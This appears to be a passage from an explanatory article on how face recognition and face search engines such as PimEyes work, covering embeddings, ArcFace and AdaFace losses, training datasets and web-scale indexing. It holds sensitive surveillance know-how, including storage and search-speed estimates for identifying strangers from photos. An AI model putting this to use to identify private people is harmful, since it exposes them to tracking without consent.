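OpenCLIP did better than AdaFace when given the full picture. AdaFace was trained on tightly cropped faces, so background clutter makes it less accurate, but a face search engine can crop the clutter out. When each network was given the crop that suited it best, AdaFace missed fewer than 1% of same-person pairs and BLIP-2 missed 18%.

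Sony and colleagues attribute the general networks' improvement on larger crops to cues such as ears, hair and shoulders. Some of the improvement may also come from how LFW was built. Two news photos of a politician often come from the same press conference, so the suit and the curtain match too. CLIP's correct match would then be based partly on the curtain rather than only on the politician.

The general networks did much worse on a larger test with 250,000 tightly cropped photos of 50,000 people from the WebFace collection. At the same FMR, CLIP matched 30.9% of same-person pairs, BLIP-2 50.2% and AdaFace 99.3%. With only one false match allowed in 100,000 comparisons, CLIP fell to 24.4% and AdaFace to 98.3%. AdaFace may have had a slight advantage because its training photos came from the same collection, though not from the same people.

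The gap depends heavily on the test. On IJB-C, a benchmark in which a comparison can pool several photos or video frames of each person, BLIP-2 reached 91.9% at a false match rate of 0.01%, against 95.4% for AdaFace. Pooling probably averages out some of the differences in clothes and lighting. On the still photos in IJB-S, a surveillance benchmark, BLIP-2 reached 67.9% and AdaFace 92.9%. At one false match per million comparisons, BLIP-2 fell to 31.7% and CLIP to 5.9%, while AdaFace reached 87.4%.

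General networks can also capture information that face networks miss. On IJB-B, a benchmark similar to IJB-C, AdaFace alone matched 72.6% of same-person pairs at one false match per million. Adding BLIP-2's scores to AdaFace's raised that to 83.3%.

### How much identity a general embedding contains

Comparing two raw embeddings might understate how much they reveal about a person, since the identifying information could be mixed with details of clothing and setting. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at the identity-checking company Persona trained a simple linear transformation on photos of 320 people to emphasize the differences between individuals. They then tested it on 80 other people, with a target false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%.

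On celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset, CLIP's embeddings matched at most about 20% of same-person pairs. DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and the copy detector SSCD each matched less than 10%, while the face networks ArcFace and AdaFace matched about 94%. On a second dataset, VGGFace2, with 16 photos per person available to the conversion, CLIP matched 14% and the face networks matched 66% to 80%.

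The exact figures are uncertain. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000, and CLIP scored 7.3% instead of 19.8% in another run in the same paper. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between general and face networks. The general embeddings do contain some identity information. Random scores would match only about 0.01% of same-person pairs at the intended threshold, so even a rate of 5% is hundreds of times better than chance.

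George and colleagues also ran a test much like the choice between Ana's face swap and her wedding photo. For each photo, they found another photo of the same person in a different setting and made a face swap that put someone else's face into the original setting. They then kept the face fixed, gradually revealed more of the background, and checked which of the two pictures was closer to the original. For the general networks, the face swap was closer with almost no background visible. For the face networks, the photo of the same person tended to remain closer even when most of the background was visible.

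In another test, the researchers tried to reconstruct faces from embeddings with four existing methods. A separate face network accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions from face recognition embeddings as the right person, depending on the method, but at most 9% of those from the general networks and SSCD with any method. A better method might recover more, so this is weak evidence that the faces are safe, but it agrees with the matching results.

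Some of the identity information seems to be separable from the rest. George and colleagues estimated which directions in CLIP's embedding differed most between people and removed 192 of its 512 dimensions. The match rate fell from 14.1% to 2.3% on VGGFace2, but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on CelebA. After this kind of removal, CLIP kept about 98% of its original accuracy at sorting everyday pictures by subject. A company could therefore make its visual search worse at recognising people without making it much worse at finding lamps or handbags.

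*Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* reports that general networks become competitive at face identification after further training on faces, even with limited data. The extra training can make them worse at their original tasks, but a search company could avoid this by running a separate face network beside the general one.

### Why the large companies hold back

Google left face recognition out of Search by Image in 2011, although it already had the technology in Picasa. Today it matches faces in Google Photos, where the Face Groups feature creates a numerical model of each face and groups the faces that probably belong to the same person, according to Google's *Face Groups retention policy*.

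The company had made the same choice when it launched Goggles. Big Think reported that Google blocked searches for information about people's faces and said it first needed to understand the effect on privacy. In *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023), the journalist Kashmir Hill, who wrote a book on face recognition, recalls Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt saying in 2011 that face recognition was the one technology Google had built and then held back, because a dictator, for example, could misuse it.

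Hill also told Allyn that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had developed a very powerful face search engine and that big technology companies had been reluctant to release such tools. Hill is the only source for the claim about Meta in Allyn's article. The account of Google's decision has more support, since Hill attributes it to Schmidt's own remarks and it fits what Google said about Goggles.

Google's current policy for Lens is less clear than this history suggests. In an undated statement, *Our approach to facial recognition*, Google says it has been "so cautious" about deploying face recognition because of bias, surveillance and privacy. It distinguishes between checking that someone is who they claim to be and picking people out of a database without their explicit consent, but does not mention Lens or image search. DomainTools found that Google tries to identify what is in a picture,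 not who. This could result from a ban on face matching or from general embeddings alone.

Microsoft is even less specific. Its help page for Bing Visual Search says users can find similar images, products, recipes and pages that include their picture, but does not mention faces. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, says the company uses PhotoDNA to scan pictures uploaded to visual search, but gives no rule on recognising people. Microsoft's *Work with images* does give a rule for a different product, the AI assistant Copilot Chat, which tries to blur all faces in an uploaded picture before the AI model receives it.

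Neither company's pages make clear whether the face features that Hu and colleagues described in 2018 still affect Bing's results, or whether Lens uses similar features.

### Whether Yandex matches faces

Investigators describe Yandex as a face search more often than any other engine. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020), a guide to human rights investigations, credits it with "excellent facial recognition algorithms". The guide cites a comparison by Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat, in which Yandex identified faces, landscapes and objects better than Google and Bing. Around the same time, the software engineer Nelson Minar wrote that an ordinary person could use Yandex to find a stranger's name from a random photo. Minar's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yandex Is Facial Recognition for the Public*, mentions successful searches for Minar and the American politician Andrew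 Yang. In 2024, DomainTools still rated Yandex the strongest of four engines for face matching.

Yandex itself doesn't promise face recognition. Its *Image search* says that the company's computer vision algorithms find exact copies and similar images, and gives kittens of the same breed as an example of similarity. Yandex Cloud's instructions for developers, *Searching for images by image*, don't mention face recognition either. Their sample query is a 1908 portrait of Leo Tolstoy, which any copy search should be able to find.

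The reports make it plausible that Yandex gives faces more weight than Google does, but they are weak evidence of how well Yandex recognises people. DomainTools says its ratings are based on personal experience, and only one of its five example pictures showed a person. Yang was running for president at the time, so there were many pages about him. A general network with some identity information could also find a few people correctly, especially if they had the same hair and glasses across photos.

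A more convincing test would use new, unpublished photos of private people whose older photos Yandex has indexed. It would also search for people who are not in the index, to measure how often Yandex returns a stranger. Even then, the results might not apply to Ana. Minar noted that the index was heavily biased towards Eastern Europe, so it may not include her wedding photo.

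## How face recognition turns a face into a vector

Software first lines up the face using the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. A neural network then computes an embedding from the pixels. ArcFace and AdaFace, the face networks that did so much better than CLIP, both work this way. People often describe face recognition as measuring the distances between facial features, and early systems did something like that, but these networks use the positions of the features only for alignment.

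After detecting a face, the software warps it so that the features are in standard positions, then encodes it as numbers for comparison, as Seaward, Talley and Beskow describe in *ArxNet Model and Data* (2023). In an example from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a surveillance image of about two million pixel values is reduced to a face crop of 12,544 pixels, then an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally a single similarity score. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) reports that almost every modern face recognition model follows this design, so PimEyes very probably does too.

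### Finding and straightening the face

A detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around each face and gives it a confidence score. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a detector called RetinaFace with a minimum score of 0.7. A blurred face in the background may score too low, and a face the detector misses never gets an embedding.

Every face that passes gets its own embedding, even if the photographer didn't mean to show it. Seaward and colleagues found 1,072 different faces in 2,828 press photos of the 2022 Emmy Awards. Some belonged to people in the background where winners gave their speeches, who appeared in photo after photo. The guests behind Ana at the wedding would get embeddings too. This also explains how PimEyes could find a foreign correspondent in a stranger's airport picture.

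The software then finds landmarks on each face, typically the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Suppose Ana's eyes in the wedding photo are at (400, 300) and (496, 328), counting pixels from the top left. One eye is 96 pixels to the right of the other and 28 pixels lower, so the eyes are 100 pixels apart and her head is tilted by about 16 degrees. The software rotates the picture by 16 degrees to level the eyes, shrinks it until they are 35 pixels apart, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. In practice, it matches all five landmarks to target positions as closely as it can, so each one ends up near its target rather than exactly on it.

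Rotating the photo corrects a tilted head but not one turned to the side, because it can't recover the half of the face that a profile view hides.

### What the crop leaves out

The network receives only the square. If Ana's eyes are 180 pixels apart in the studio portrait, the square covers about 576 by 576 pixels of the original, or 17% of the picture. Most of the blouse and the backdrop are outside it, so they can't affect the embedding.

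The crop usually still includes glasses, make-up and part of the hairline, and often a little background beside the cheeks. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that crops have become tighter over the years.

A network can still learn the wrong cues if its training photos are bad enough. When a face is too blurred to identify, the network can get the right answer in training only by using something else in the crop. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) warn in *AdaFace* that networks will then exploit clothing colour or even image resolution.

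### Learned features instead of measurements

The common account of face recognition, in which a system compares distances between facial landmarks, describes how early systems worked. In the 1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe's system relied on people to mark the landmarks by hand. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated system in 1973. According to the history by Kim and colleagues, early systems compared geometric distances, while later ones used patterns of light and texture, and then features that a network learns for itself.

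A modern network starts with the 37,632 colour values in the crop. In a convolutional network, the most common kind, each layer slides small filters across the image. A filter multiplies the values in a small area by a set of weights and adds up the results. Early filters tend to respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers combine their outputs over larger areas, and the last layer produces the embedding. The network learns the weights during training, and nobody programs it to measure specific features such as the width of a nose.

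Alignment also removes the most familiar of the supposed measurements, the distance between the eyes, by making it nearly the same for everyone. The crop still shows proportions, such as the length of the nose relative to the width of the mouth, and the network may well use them, but it could equally use the shape of an eyelid or the texture of the skin. Scars, expression and signs of age contribute to the same embedding. Kim and colleagues describe the embedding as opaque because it is hard to work out which of these features produced a match.

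The individual numbers in an embedding don't have fixed meanings. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* tested searches in which the query's embedding came from one network and the stored embeddings from another. The right person ranked first less than 1% of the time. If the seventh number, for example, were always the width of the mouth, such a search would work. A single linear transformation, which replaces each number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, raised the success rate by almost 99 percentage points on the news photos in the LFW dataset. The networks had evidently learned much the same relationships between faces but expressed them in different coordinates.

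A few recent networks receive facial landmark positions as an extra input. KP-RPE, for example, uses these positions to track which part of the face each piece of the image shows when the head is turned. It still compares faces by their learned embeddings, not by a list of distances between landmarks.

### Comparing Ana's photos by hand

The last step before a comparison is to scale the embedding to length one. Suppose a network produces four numbers instead of 512, and its output for Ana's portrait is 14, 10, −10 and 2. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(196 + 100 + 100 + 4) = 20. Dividing each number by 20 gives 0.7, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1.

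*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings that each have length one. The software multiplies the first number of one embedding by the first number of the other, does the same for the remaining positions, and adds the products. All the embeddings in this table are invented.

| Picture | Embedding | Products with the portrait's numbers | Cosine similarity |
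|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's portrait | 0.7, 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Wedding photo | 0.4, 0.8, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Lookalike | 0.7, 0.1, −0.1, 0.7 | 0.49 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Face swap | 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.56 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.04 | 0.30 |

The last three results, multiplied by 100, are the scores that the imaginary face search engine gave these pictures earlier. The lookalike's first number, unlike the wedding photo's, is exactly the same as the portrait's, but the score depends only on the total.

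The face swap gets the lowest score, 0.30, even though most of its pixels come from Ana's portrait. A real network would usually give an unrelated woman a score closer to zero. But a face swap might score somewhat higher than an ordinary photo of that woman, because swapping software often keeps the outline of the original face.

A cosine similarity also corresponds to an angle. The wedding photo is 42 degrees from the portrait, the lookalike 49 and the face swap 73. Identical embeddings would be 0 degrees apart, and unrelated ones about 90.

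### Training with three photos at a time

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google directly on distances between faces. They used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. Each training example, or triplet, had three photos: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* showing the same person, and a negative *n* showing someone else. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, was:

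Loss = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(a) is the embedding of the anchor, scaled to length one, and the double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two embeddings. The margin α was 0.2, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the triplets. Bing's researchers later used the same kind of penalty but based it on people's judgements of similarity instead of identity.

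For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. In the invented example, the squared distance from the portrait is 0.52 for the wedding photo, 0.68 for the lookalike, and 1.40 for the woman in the face swap. If all of them were in the training set, the triplet with the lookalike would have a penalty of 0.52 − 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.04, so training would push her a little further away. The triplet with the woman from the face swap gives 0.52 − 1.40 + 0.2 = −0.68, which counts as zero, so the network would learn nothing from it.

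Most triplets are like the second one, because most people look nothing like each other. Even a small collection of 1,000 people with 20 photos each has 7.6 billion possible triplets, and few of them are useful. Schroff and colleagues found that choosing only the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. They preferred negatives that were further from the anchor than the positive was, but by less than the margin, as Ana's lookalike is.

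FaceNet is also good evidence that face recognition doesn't depend on landmarks. The researchers cropped faces with tight boxes, which they shifted and resized but didn't align on the eyes or mouth. FaceNet still classified 99.63% of LFW's test pairs correctly.

### The ArcFace loss

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) avoids the search for useful triplets by giving each person in the training set a centre, a list of 512 numbers scaled to length one. Training adjusts these centres along with the network. The network is trained to put each photo close to its own person's centre and far from all the others. One photo can then be compared with every person in the training set at once.

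The loss has the same basic form as CLIP's, with the people in the training set in place of captions:

Loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Aᵢ / (Aᵢ + Bᵢ) )

Aᵢ = exp(s · cos(θᵢ + m))

Bᵢ = Σⱼ exp(s · cos θᵢⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of photos in the batch, 512 in the original experiments |
| i | One photo in the batch |
| j | A person in the training set other than the one in photo i |
| θᵢ | Angle between the embedding of photo i and the correct person's centre |
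| θᵢⱼ | Angle between the embedding of photo i and the centre of person j |
| m | Angular margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees |
| s | Scale factor, 64 |
| Aᵢ, Bᵢ | The correct person's part of the total, and everyone else's part |
| Σᵢ, Σⱼ | Sums over all photos in the batch, and over all the other people |
| exp, log | The number *e* raised to a power, and the natural logarithm |

The margin m makes the task harder during training by adding 29 degrees to the angle between a photo and the correct centre, but not to the other angles. This makes the photo appear to be a much worse match than it is.

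Suppose the training set has only two people, Ana and a stranger, and one of Ana's photos is 65 degrees from the stranger's centre. The table shows what happens at two distances from Ana's own centre.

| | 40° from Ana's centre, no margin | 40° from Ana's centre, with margin | 30° from Ana's centre, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle used for Ana | 40° | 68.6° | 58.6° |
| Its cosine | 0.766 | 0.364 | 0.520 |
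| Cosine for the stranger (65°) | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| Difference, multiplied by 64 | 22.0 | −3.7 | 6.3 |
| Ana's share of the total | almost 100% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| Loss | almost 0 | 3.77 | 0.002 |

Without the margin, training barely moves the photo any closer once it is 40 degrees from Ana's centre, because her share is already within a billionth of 100%. With the margin, the same photo still produces a large loss, so training keeps moving it closer. By 30 degrees the loss has almost disappeared. Deng and colleagues observed something close to this in real training, where the angles started at around 90 degrees and ended at around 30.

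Photos of each person therefore end up in a tight group, with empty space between the groups. That space matters because the network will later process photos of people who weren't in its training set. After training, the researchers discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. A search engine can compare two photos of Ana without having a centre for her.

Having a margin seems to matter much more than its exact form. Deng and colleagues trained the same network with several losses and tested it on AgeDB-30, a set of photo pairs with large age gaps. The network classified 88.7% of the pairs correctly without a margin and 90.0% with the triplet loss. Accuracy was 95.2% with ArcFace, which adds a margin to the angle, and 94.6% with CosFace, a slightly earlier method that subtracts a margin from the cosine.

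### AdaFace and poor photos

Scaling an embedding to length one discards its original length, which carries some information about photo quality. In the AdaFace paper, Kim and colleagues found that sharper training photos tended to produce longer embeddings. The correlation between length and a standard image quality score was 0.52, so length is only a rough guide to quality, but it takes no extra computation.

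AdaFace uses an embedding's length to change the margin from photo to photo. It converts the length into a score q, which runs from −1 for the shortest embeddings in a batch to 1 for the longest. It then replaces cos(θᵢ + m) in the ArcFace loss with cos(θᵢ − mq) − mq − m, where m is 0.4. This gives ArcFace's margin at q = −1 and CosFace's at q = 0.

The change affects how much the network learns from difficult photos. If a sharp photo of Ana is far from her centre, the network probably still has something to learn about her face, so AdaFace gives the photo extra weight. If a blurred photo is far from her centre, it may contain nothing that could identify her, so AdaFace gives it less weight. A sharp photo with the wrong name on it also gets extra weight, a weakness that the method's inventors acknowledge.

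On good photos, AdaFace and ArcFace perform almost the same, scoring 99.82% and 99.83% on LFW. The gap was larger in an IJB-S test that compares surveillance video with a single good photo of each person. When both were trained on the same photo collection, MS1MV2, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 65% of searches and ArcFace in 57%. With a newer collection, WebFace4M, AdaFace reached 70% and ArcFace 69%, so better training photos improved ArcFace by more than the new loss did.

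### Transformer networks

Some newer face networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that cuts the face crop into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. With patches 8 pixels wide, a standard crop would give 196 patches. In each layer, every patch can take in information from every other patch, so the network can relate the two corners of the mouth from the first layer. A convolutional network needs several layers to do this, because each layer combines only neighbouring areas.

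Transformers have so far improved only slightly on convolutional networks. Researchers at ByteDance compared LVFace with the best convolutional networks trained on the same photos. On the IJB-C benchmark, at a false match rate of 0.01%, LVFace matched 98.06% of same-person pairs, compared with 98.01% for the best convolutional network. Transformers also need more training data. ArcFace, now eight years old, is still the usual baseline for new methods, according to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*.

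### Millions of celebrities

The networks learn from photos of real people, mostly celebrities, that researchers and companies have collected from the web. The table gives the approximate sizes of some of the best-known collections.

| Training set | People | Photos | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 10,000 | 0.5 million | Public |
| Google's set for FaceNet (2015) | 8 million | 200 million | Private |
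| Facebook's set (2015) | 10 million | 500 million | Private |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | 100,000 | 10 million | Withdrawn |
| WebFace42M | 2 million | 42 million | Public |

To build WebFace42M, Zhu and colleagues took about four million names from the film database IMDb and the knowledge base Freebase. They searched Google Images for each name and downloaded up to 200 pictures per person. This gave them 260 million faces, many labeled with the wrong name because a search for an actor also returns pictures of co-stars.

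The team could not check them by hand, so it used face recognition to clean its own training data. A network found the largest group of similar faces under each name and discarded the rest. The researchers then trained a better network on what remained and repeated the process. They estimate that fewer than 10% of the labels in the final set are wrong, compared with about half in MS-Celeb-1M. Dai and colleagues give the exact size as 42,474,558 images of 2,059,906 people, an average of about 21 images per person.

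With the same network and loss, replacing MS1MV2 with WebFace42M reduced the share of missed matches on IJB-C from 4.0% to 2.3%. The gains from larger training sets may be running out. In their history, Kim and colleagues plot accuracy against training set size, and the curve flattens at around 42 million photos. However, WebFace42M is the largest set in the plot, so this is weak evidence about what a larger one would do.

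Few of these people agreed to take part. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M withdrew it because the people in it had not consented, but ArcFace and AdaFace were trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of it. The WebFace team also reused MS-Celeb-1M's list of names. When Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, they found likely matches for 88.6% of them. Withdrawing the original seems to have done little to remove those people from face recognition research.

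### Why age, pose and light still matter

The ArcFace loss has no term for age, so the network learns to tolerate ageing only from people who appear both young and old under the same name in the training set. The loss falls when the embeddings of those photos move closer together. The network learns to tolerate changes in pose and lighting in the same way. It gets little training on changes that are rare in the photos, such as a dim hall combined with a face turned well to one side.

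Even unlimited training wouldn't make the network tolerate every change in a person's appearance. A fuller face or a softer jawline may mean that Ana is eight years older, or it may mean that the photo shows a different woman. A network that ignored such features would match Ana's photos more easily but would also confuse her with more strangers. Other changes remove information that training can't recover, as when deep shadow hides the shape of the eyes. Deng and colleagues found that differences in age and pose clearly widened the angle between the vectors for two photos of the same person, and *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) reported that differences in pose reduced accuracy much more when the search included many other people.

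An embedding also keeps more than identity, even though the training labels contain only identity. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) used a linear transformation to convert face embeddings into the coordinates of a general network trained on pictures and text, which made visual and descriptive information about the face readable. So if Ana wore glasses in the portrait but not at the wedding, the glasses could well account for some of the distance between the two embeddings.

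### Why lookalikes get similar embeddings

Two people who look alike produce similar crops, and a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs unless it has been trained to separate them. The ArcFace loss trains the network to separate only the people in the training set. On LFW, a network trained with this loss put photos an average of 28 degrees from the centre of their own person's embeddings, and the nearest other person's centre was an average of 67 degrees away. That is a wide gap, but LFW is a small collection, and some strangers in a much larger one will be far closer together.

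Ana and her lookalike are presumably not celebrities, so the network was not trained to tell them apart. It has to rely on features that helped it separate other people. Dai and colleagues warn that such networks are better at separating people in their training set than people they have never encountered, and that tests that include celebrities from the training set can make a network appear more accurate than it is.

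The cleaning of WebFace42M may make lookalikes even harder to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues wanted to find celebrities listed under two names, so they compared the average embeddings of different names. If the cosine similarity was above 0.7, they merged the two sets of photos. If it was between 0.5 and 0.7, they deleted the smaller set. This could also have merged or deleted photos of two celebrities who merely looked alike, depriving the network of the examples it most needed. They had good reason to accept that risk, since duplicate names would have taught the network to push one person's photos apart.

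With identical twins, the problem may have no good solution, because there may be very little in the photos to separate them.

### Unlocking a phone and searching for a stranger

A phone that recognises its owner's face performs verification, a one-to-one comparison. It stores an embedding of the owner's face, computes another from the face in front of the camera, and unlocks if their similarity reaches a threshold. A face search engine performs identification, a one-to-many search through its index. The same embeddings work for both, so a company could use one network to unlock phones and to search the web for faces.

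The two tasks carry very different risks of error. Ana's lookalike could unlock her phone only if the lookalike picked it up and the threshold was low enough. But every search for Ana compares her face with the lookalike's and with every other face in the index. The wedding photo must score higher than all of them to come first, and each face added to the index is another chance for a false match.

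Identification is easier if the person is certain to be in the index, because the software only has to rank the candidates. In a web search, the person may not be there. If the index has no other photo of Ana, the correct response is to return nothing, but some face will still be the closest match to hers.

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched an index of police photos of 12,926 Black men using ten AdaFace networks. The networks had the same design and training photos and differed only in their random starting weights. When the query picture was clear and the index included an older photo of the same man, all ten networks agreed on the top result in 99.9% of searches, and they were almost always right.

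When the man was absent, the ten networks ranked an average of 4.3 different men first per search. Which stranger is the closest match therefore seems to depend in large part on chance differences in training rather than on a resemblance that any network would detect. But in about 6% of these searches, all ten ranked the same wrong man first.

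## How a face search engine builds and searches its index of the web

When someone uploads a photo to PimEyes, the software searches an index that the company built beforehand, rather than the web itself. Ana's wedding photo can turn up only if the company's crawler had already reached the page it was on.

### From a wedding gallery into the index

Suppose the friend who took the photo put it in a public online gallery. The crawler follows a link to the page and downloads it along with its pictures. The software then computes an embedding for every face in them. If Ana is sitting at a table with nine other guests, the photo adds ten embeddings to the index. The engine stores each one with the page's address and usually a small preview picture. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, Clearview AI also keeps a description of the page and sometimes a location.

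None of this requires a name. The other nine guests are now searchable too, even if they have never posted a photo of themselves.

A crawler can't normally get past a login, so a private gallery stays out of the index. The index can also be out of date. If the friend deletes the gallery, the embeddings may remain until the crawler returns, and the link will be broken.

### From Ana's portrait to a list of pages

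To search with Ana's studio portrait, the software computes its embedding with the same network that processed the web photos. It then looks for the most similar embeddings in the index, sorts them by score, and shows the preview pictures with links to the pages. Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, a guide for investigators, notes that users can upload up to five photos of the same person for one search.

The engine returns pages, and the user has to infer the name from them. If the gallery's title is "Julia and Tom's wedding", a hasty user might conclude that Ana is Julia, even though the engine matched Ana's face correctly.

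PimEyes users have to pay to open the pages where matching photos appear. Free searches show the photos with only part of each web address, but that can be enough to track down a photo. Bellingcat searched for Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, and recognised a newspaper's site from part of an address. It then used Google to search that site for Bhutto's name and found the same photo. This method would be much less useful with a photo of a stranger, because it depends on knowing the person's name.

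Clearview may soon automate the work of identifying a person from the web pages its search finds. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 the company was testing a tool that starts with a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases and social accounts. If the match is wrong, those details will be about the wrong person.

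### Storing 10 billion faces

In August 2026, PimEyes advertised more than 10 billion images on its home page. The table shows how much space an index of that size would need with one face per image. The sizes of the page address and preview picture are guesses.

| Stored item | Size of each | Total for 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Face embedding, 512 numbers of 4 bytes | 2,048 bytes | about 20 terabytes |
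| Compressed face embedding | 64 bytes | 640 gigabytes |
| 256-bit image hash, such as PDQ | 32 bytes | 320 gigabytes |
| Page address | 100 bytes | 1 terabyte |
| Preview picture | 5,000 bytes | 50 terabytes |

Once compressed, the embeddings take only twice as much space as image hashes, and less than the page addresses. They would fit on a single ordinary hard drive, so storage isn't a major obstacle to running a face search engine, even for a small company. PimEyes, for example, had a team of 12 in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025).

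### Finding similar faces quickly

Comparing one query with 10 billion full embeddings takes about five trillion multiplications. PimEyes advertises results in under five seconds. To search this quickly at a reasonable cost, engines generally use approximate nearest-neighbour search, a group of methods that find most of the closest embeddings with much less computation.

Product quantisation produces the 64-byte codes. The software cuts each embedding of 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight. For each group it has 256 typical patterns, worked out in advance from a large sample of faces, and it stores only the number of the closest pattern. A number from 0 to 255 fits in one byte, so the 64 groups take 64 bytes.

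Compressing the embeddings this way makes the similarity scores less precise. In the invented example with four numbers per face, the software could split the wedding photo's embedding into two pairs, (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). If the closest patterns are (0.5, 0.7) and (−0.1, −0.5), the photo's similarity to Ana's portrait is 0.70 instead of 0.74. The lookalike's pairs might become (0.8, 0) and (−0.1, 0.7), which gives 0.68 instead of 0.66. The wedding photo still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, and slightly worse patterns would put the lookalike ahead. An engine can correct such errors by keeping the full embeddings on disk and using them to rescore the best few thousand candidates.

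The codes also make searches faster. At the start of a search, the software multiplies each group of the query's numbers by each of the 256 patterns for that group and stores the results. It can then score any face in the index by looking up 64 of these results and adding them.

Inverted lists let a search ignore most of the index. As Seaward and colleagues explain, each list holds the embeddings close to one central point. With 100,000 lists, an index of 10 billion faces would average 100,000 faces per list. The software compares the query with the 100,000 centres, opens perhaps the nearest 100 lists, and scores the 10 million faces in them, or 0.1% of the index.

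This is how a search can skip a true match. In the next table, the software has divided the invented embeddings between two lists, with centres at (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, −0.1, −0.7).

| Picture | Similarity to centre A | Similarity to centre B | List | Similarity to Ana's portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's portrait (the query) | 0.90 | 0.40 | Search starts in A | 1.00 |
| Wedding photo | 0.46 | 0.90 | B | 0.74 |
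| Lookalike | 0.64 | −0.34 | A | 0.66 |
| Face swap | 0.42 | −0.50 | A | 0.30 |

A search that opens only list A returns the lookalike and misses the wedding photo, although the wedding photo is the better match. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the software never computes a score for a face in an unopened list. Opening list B as well would find the photo but take longer.

A graph index instead links each embedding to a few dozen of its near neighbours. A search starts at some point in the graph, scores that point's neighbours, moves to the one most similar to the query, and repeats until no neighbour is closer. It may need only a few thousand comparisons, even in a very large index. But the search can stop too early if it reaches a group of fairly similar faces with no link towards the wedding photo. To reduce this risk, the software usually follows several promising routes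 at once. With 32 links per face at five bytes each, the links for 10 billion faces would also take up 1.6 terabytes, more than twice as much as the compressed embeddings.

PimEyes hasn't said which methods it uses. According to Bellingcat, its most expensive plan includes a "deep search" that is supposed to search the index more thoroughly. An obvious way to do this would be to open more lists or follow more routes through a graph.

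### The 80-million-face experiment

*Face Search at Scale* (Wang, Otto and Jain, 2015) described a complete system of this kind two years before PimEyes existed. Their crawler downloaded millions of web images, and they kept those in which a standard detector found a face, collecting 80 million faces in total. According to the paper, the largest index in earlier published research had about a million.

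Their system first compared the query with a 64-byte code for each face. It then passed a shortlist to a slower commercial face matcher and combined the scores from both steps. The researchers ran each method on one processor core.

| Method | 5 million faces | 80 million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher checks every face | 30 seconds | about 480 seconds (estimated) |
| Compressed embeddings only | 0.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
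| Compressed embeddings, then the commercial matcher on a shortlist | 1.3 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

The two-stage search was also more accurate than either method alone. On the index of 5 million faces, it scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that rewards ranking a person's other photos near the top. The compressed embeddings scored 0.52 and the commercial matcher 0.36.

Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid checking every face, but the results were drastically worse. Newer networks place photos of the same person closer together, so inverted lists probably miss fewer matches today. A company could also check every face instead of using inverted lists. At the speed of the 2015 system, one core would take about 14 minutes to check 10 billion compressed faces, so around 170 cores could do it in five seconds.

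The researchers then tested the system on the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. They added six press photos of the two bombers, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, to the 80 million faces, and searched with five poor-quality images that the FBI had released before identifying them. Only one image, of Tamerlan, led to a useful result. (The paper's abstract names Dzhokhar, but the detailed results show his older brother.) The search using compressed embeddings ranked one of the press photos of Tamerlan 2,952nd. A shortlist of 1,000 therefore left that photo out, but with a shortlist of 10,000, the commercial matcher received it and moved it up to eighth place.

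For the other four images, no photo of the right man ranked higher than about 875,000th. A longer shortlist would hardly have helped, because the embeddings were too different. The system often returned faces photographed under similar conditions instead, such as other people in sunglasses when the suspect wore sunglasses, or other blurred faces when his was blurred.

### What the companies say they index

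The figures in this table come from the companies, and nobody outside them seems to have checked the totals.

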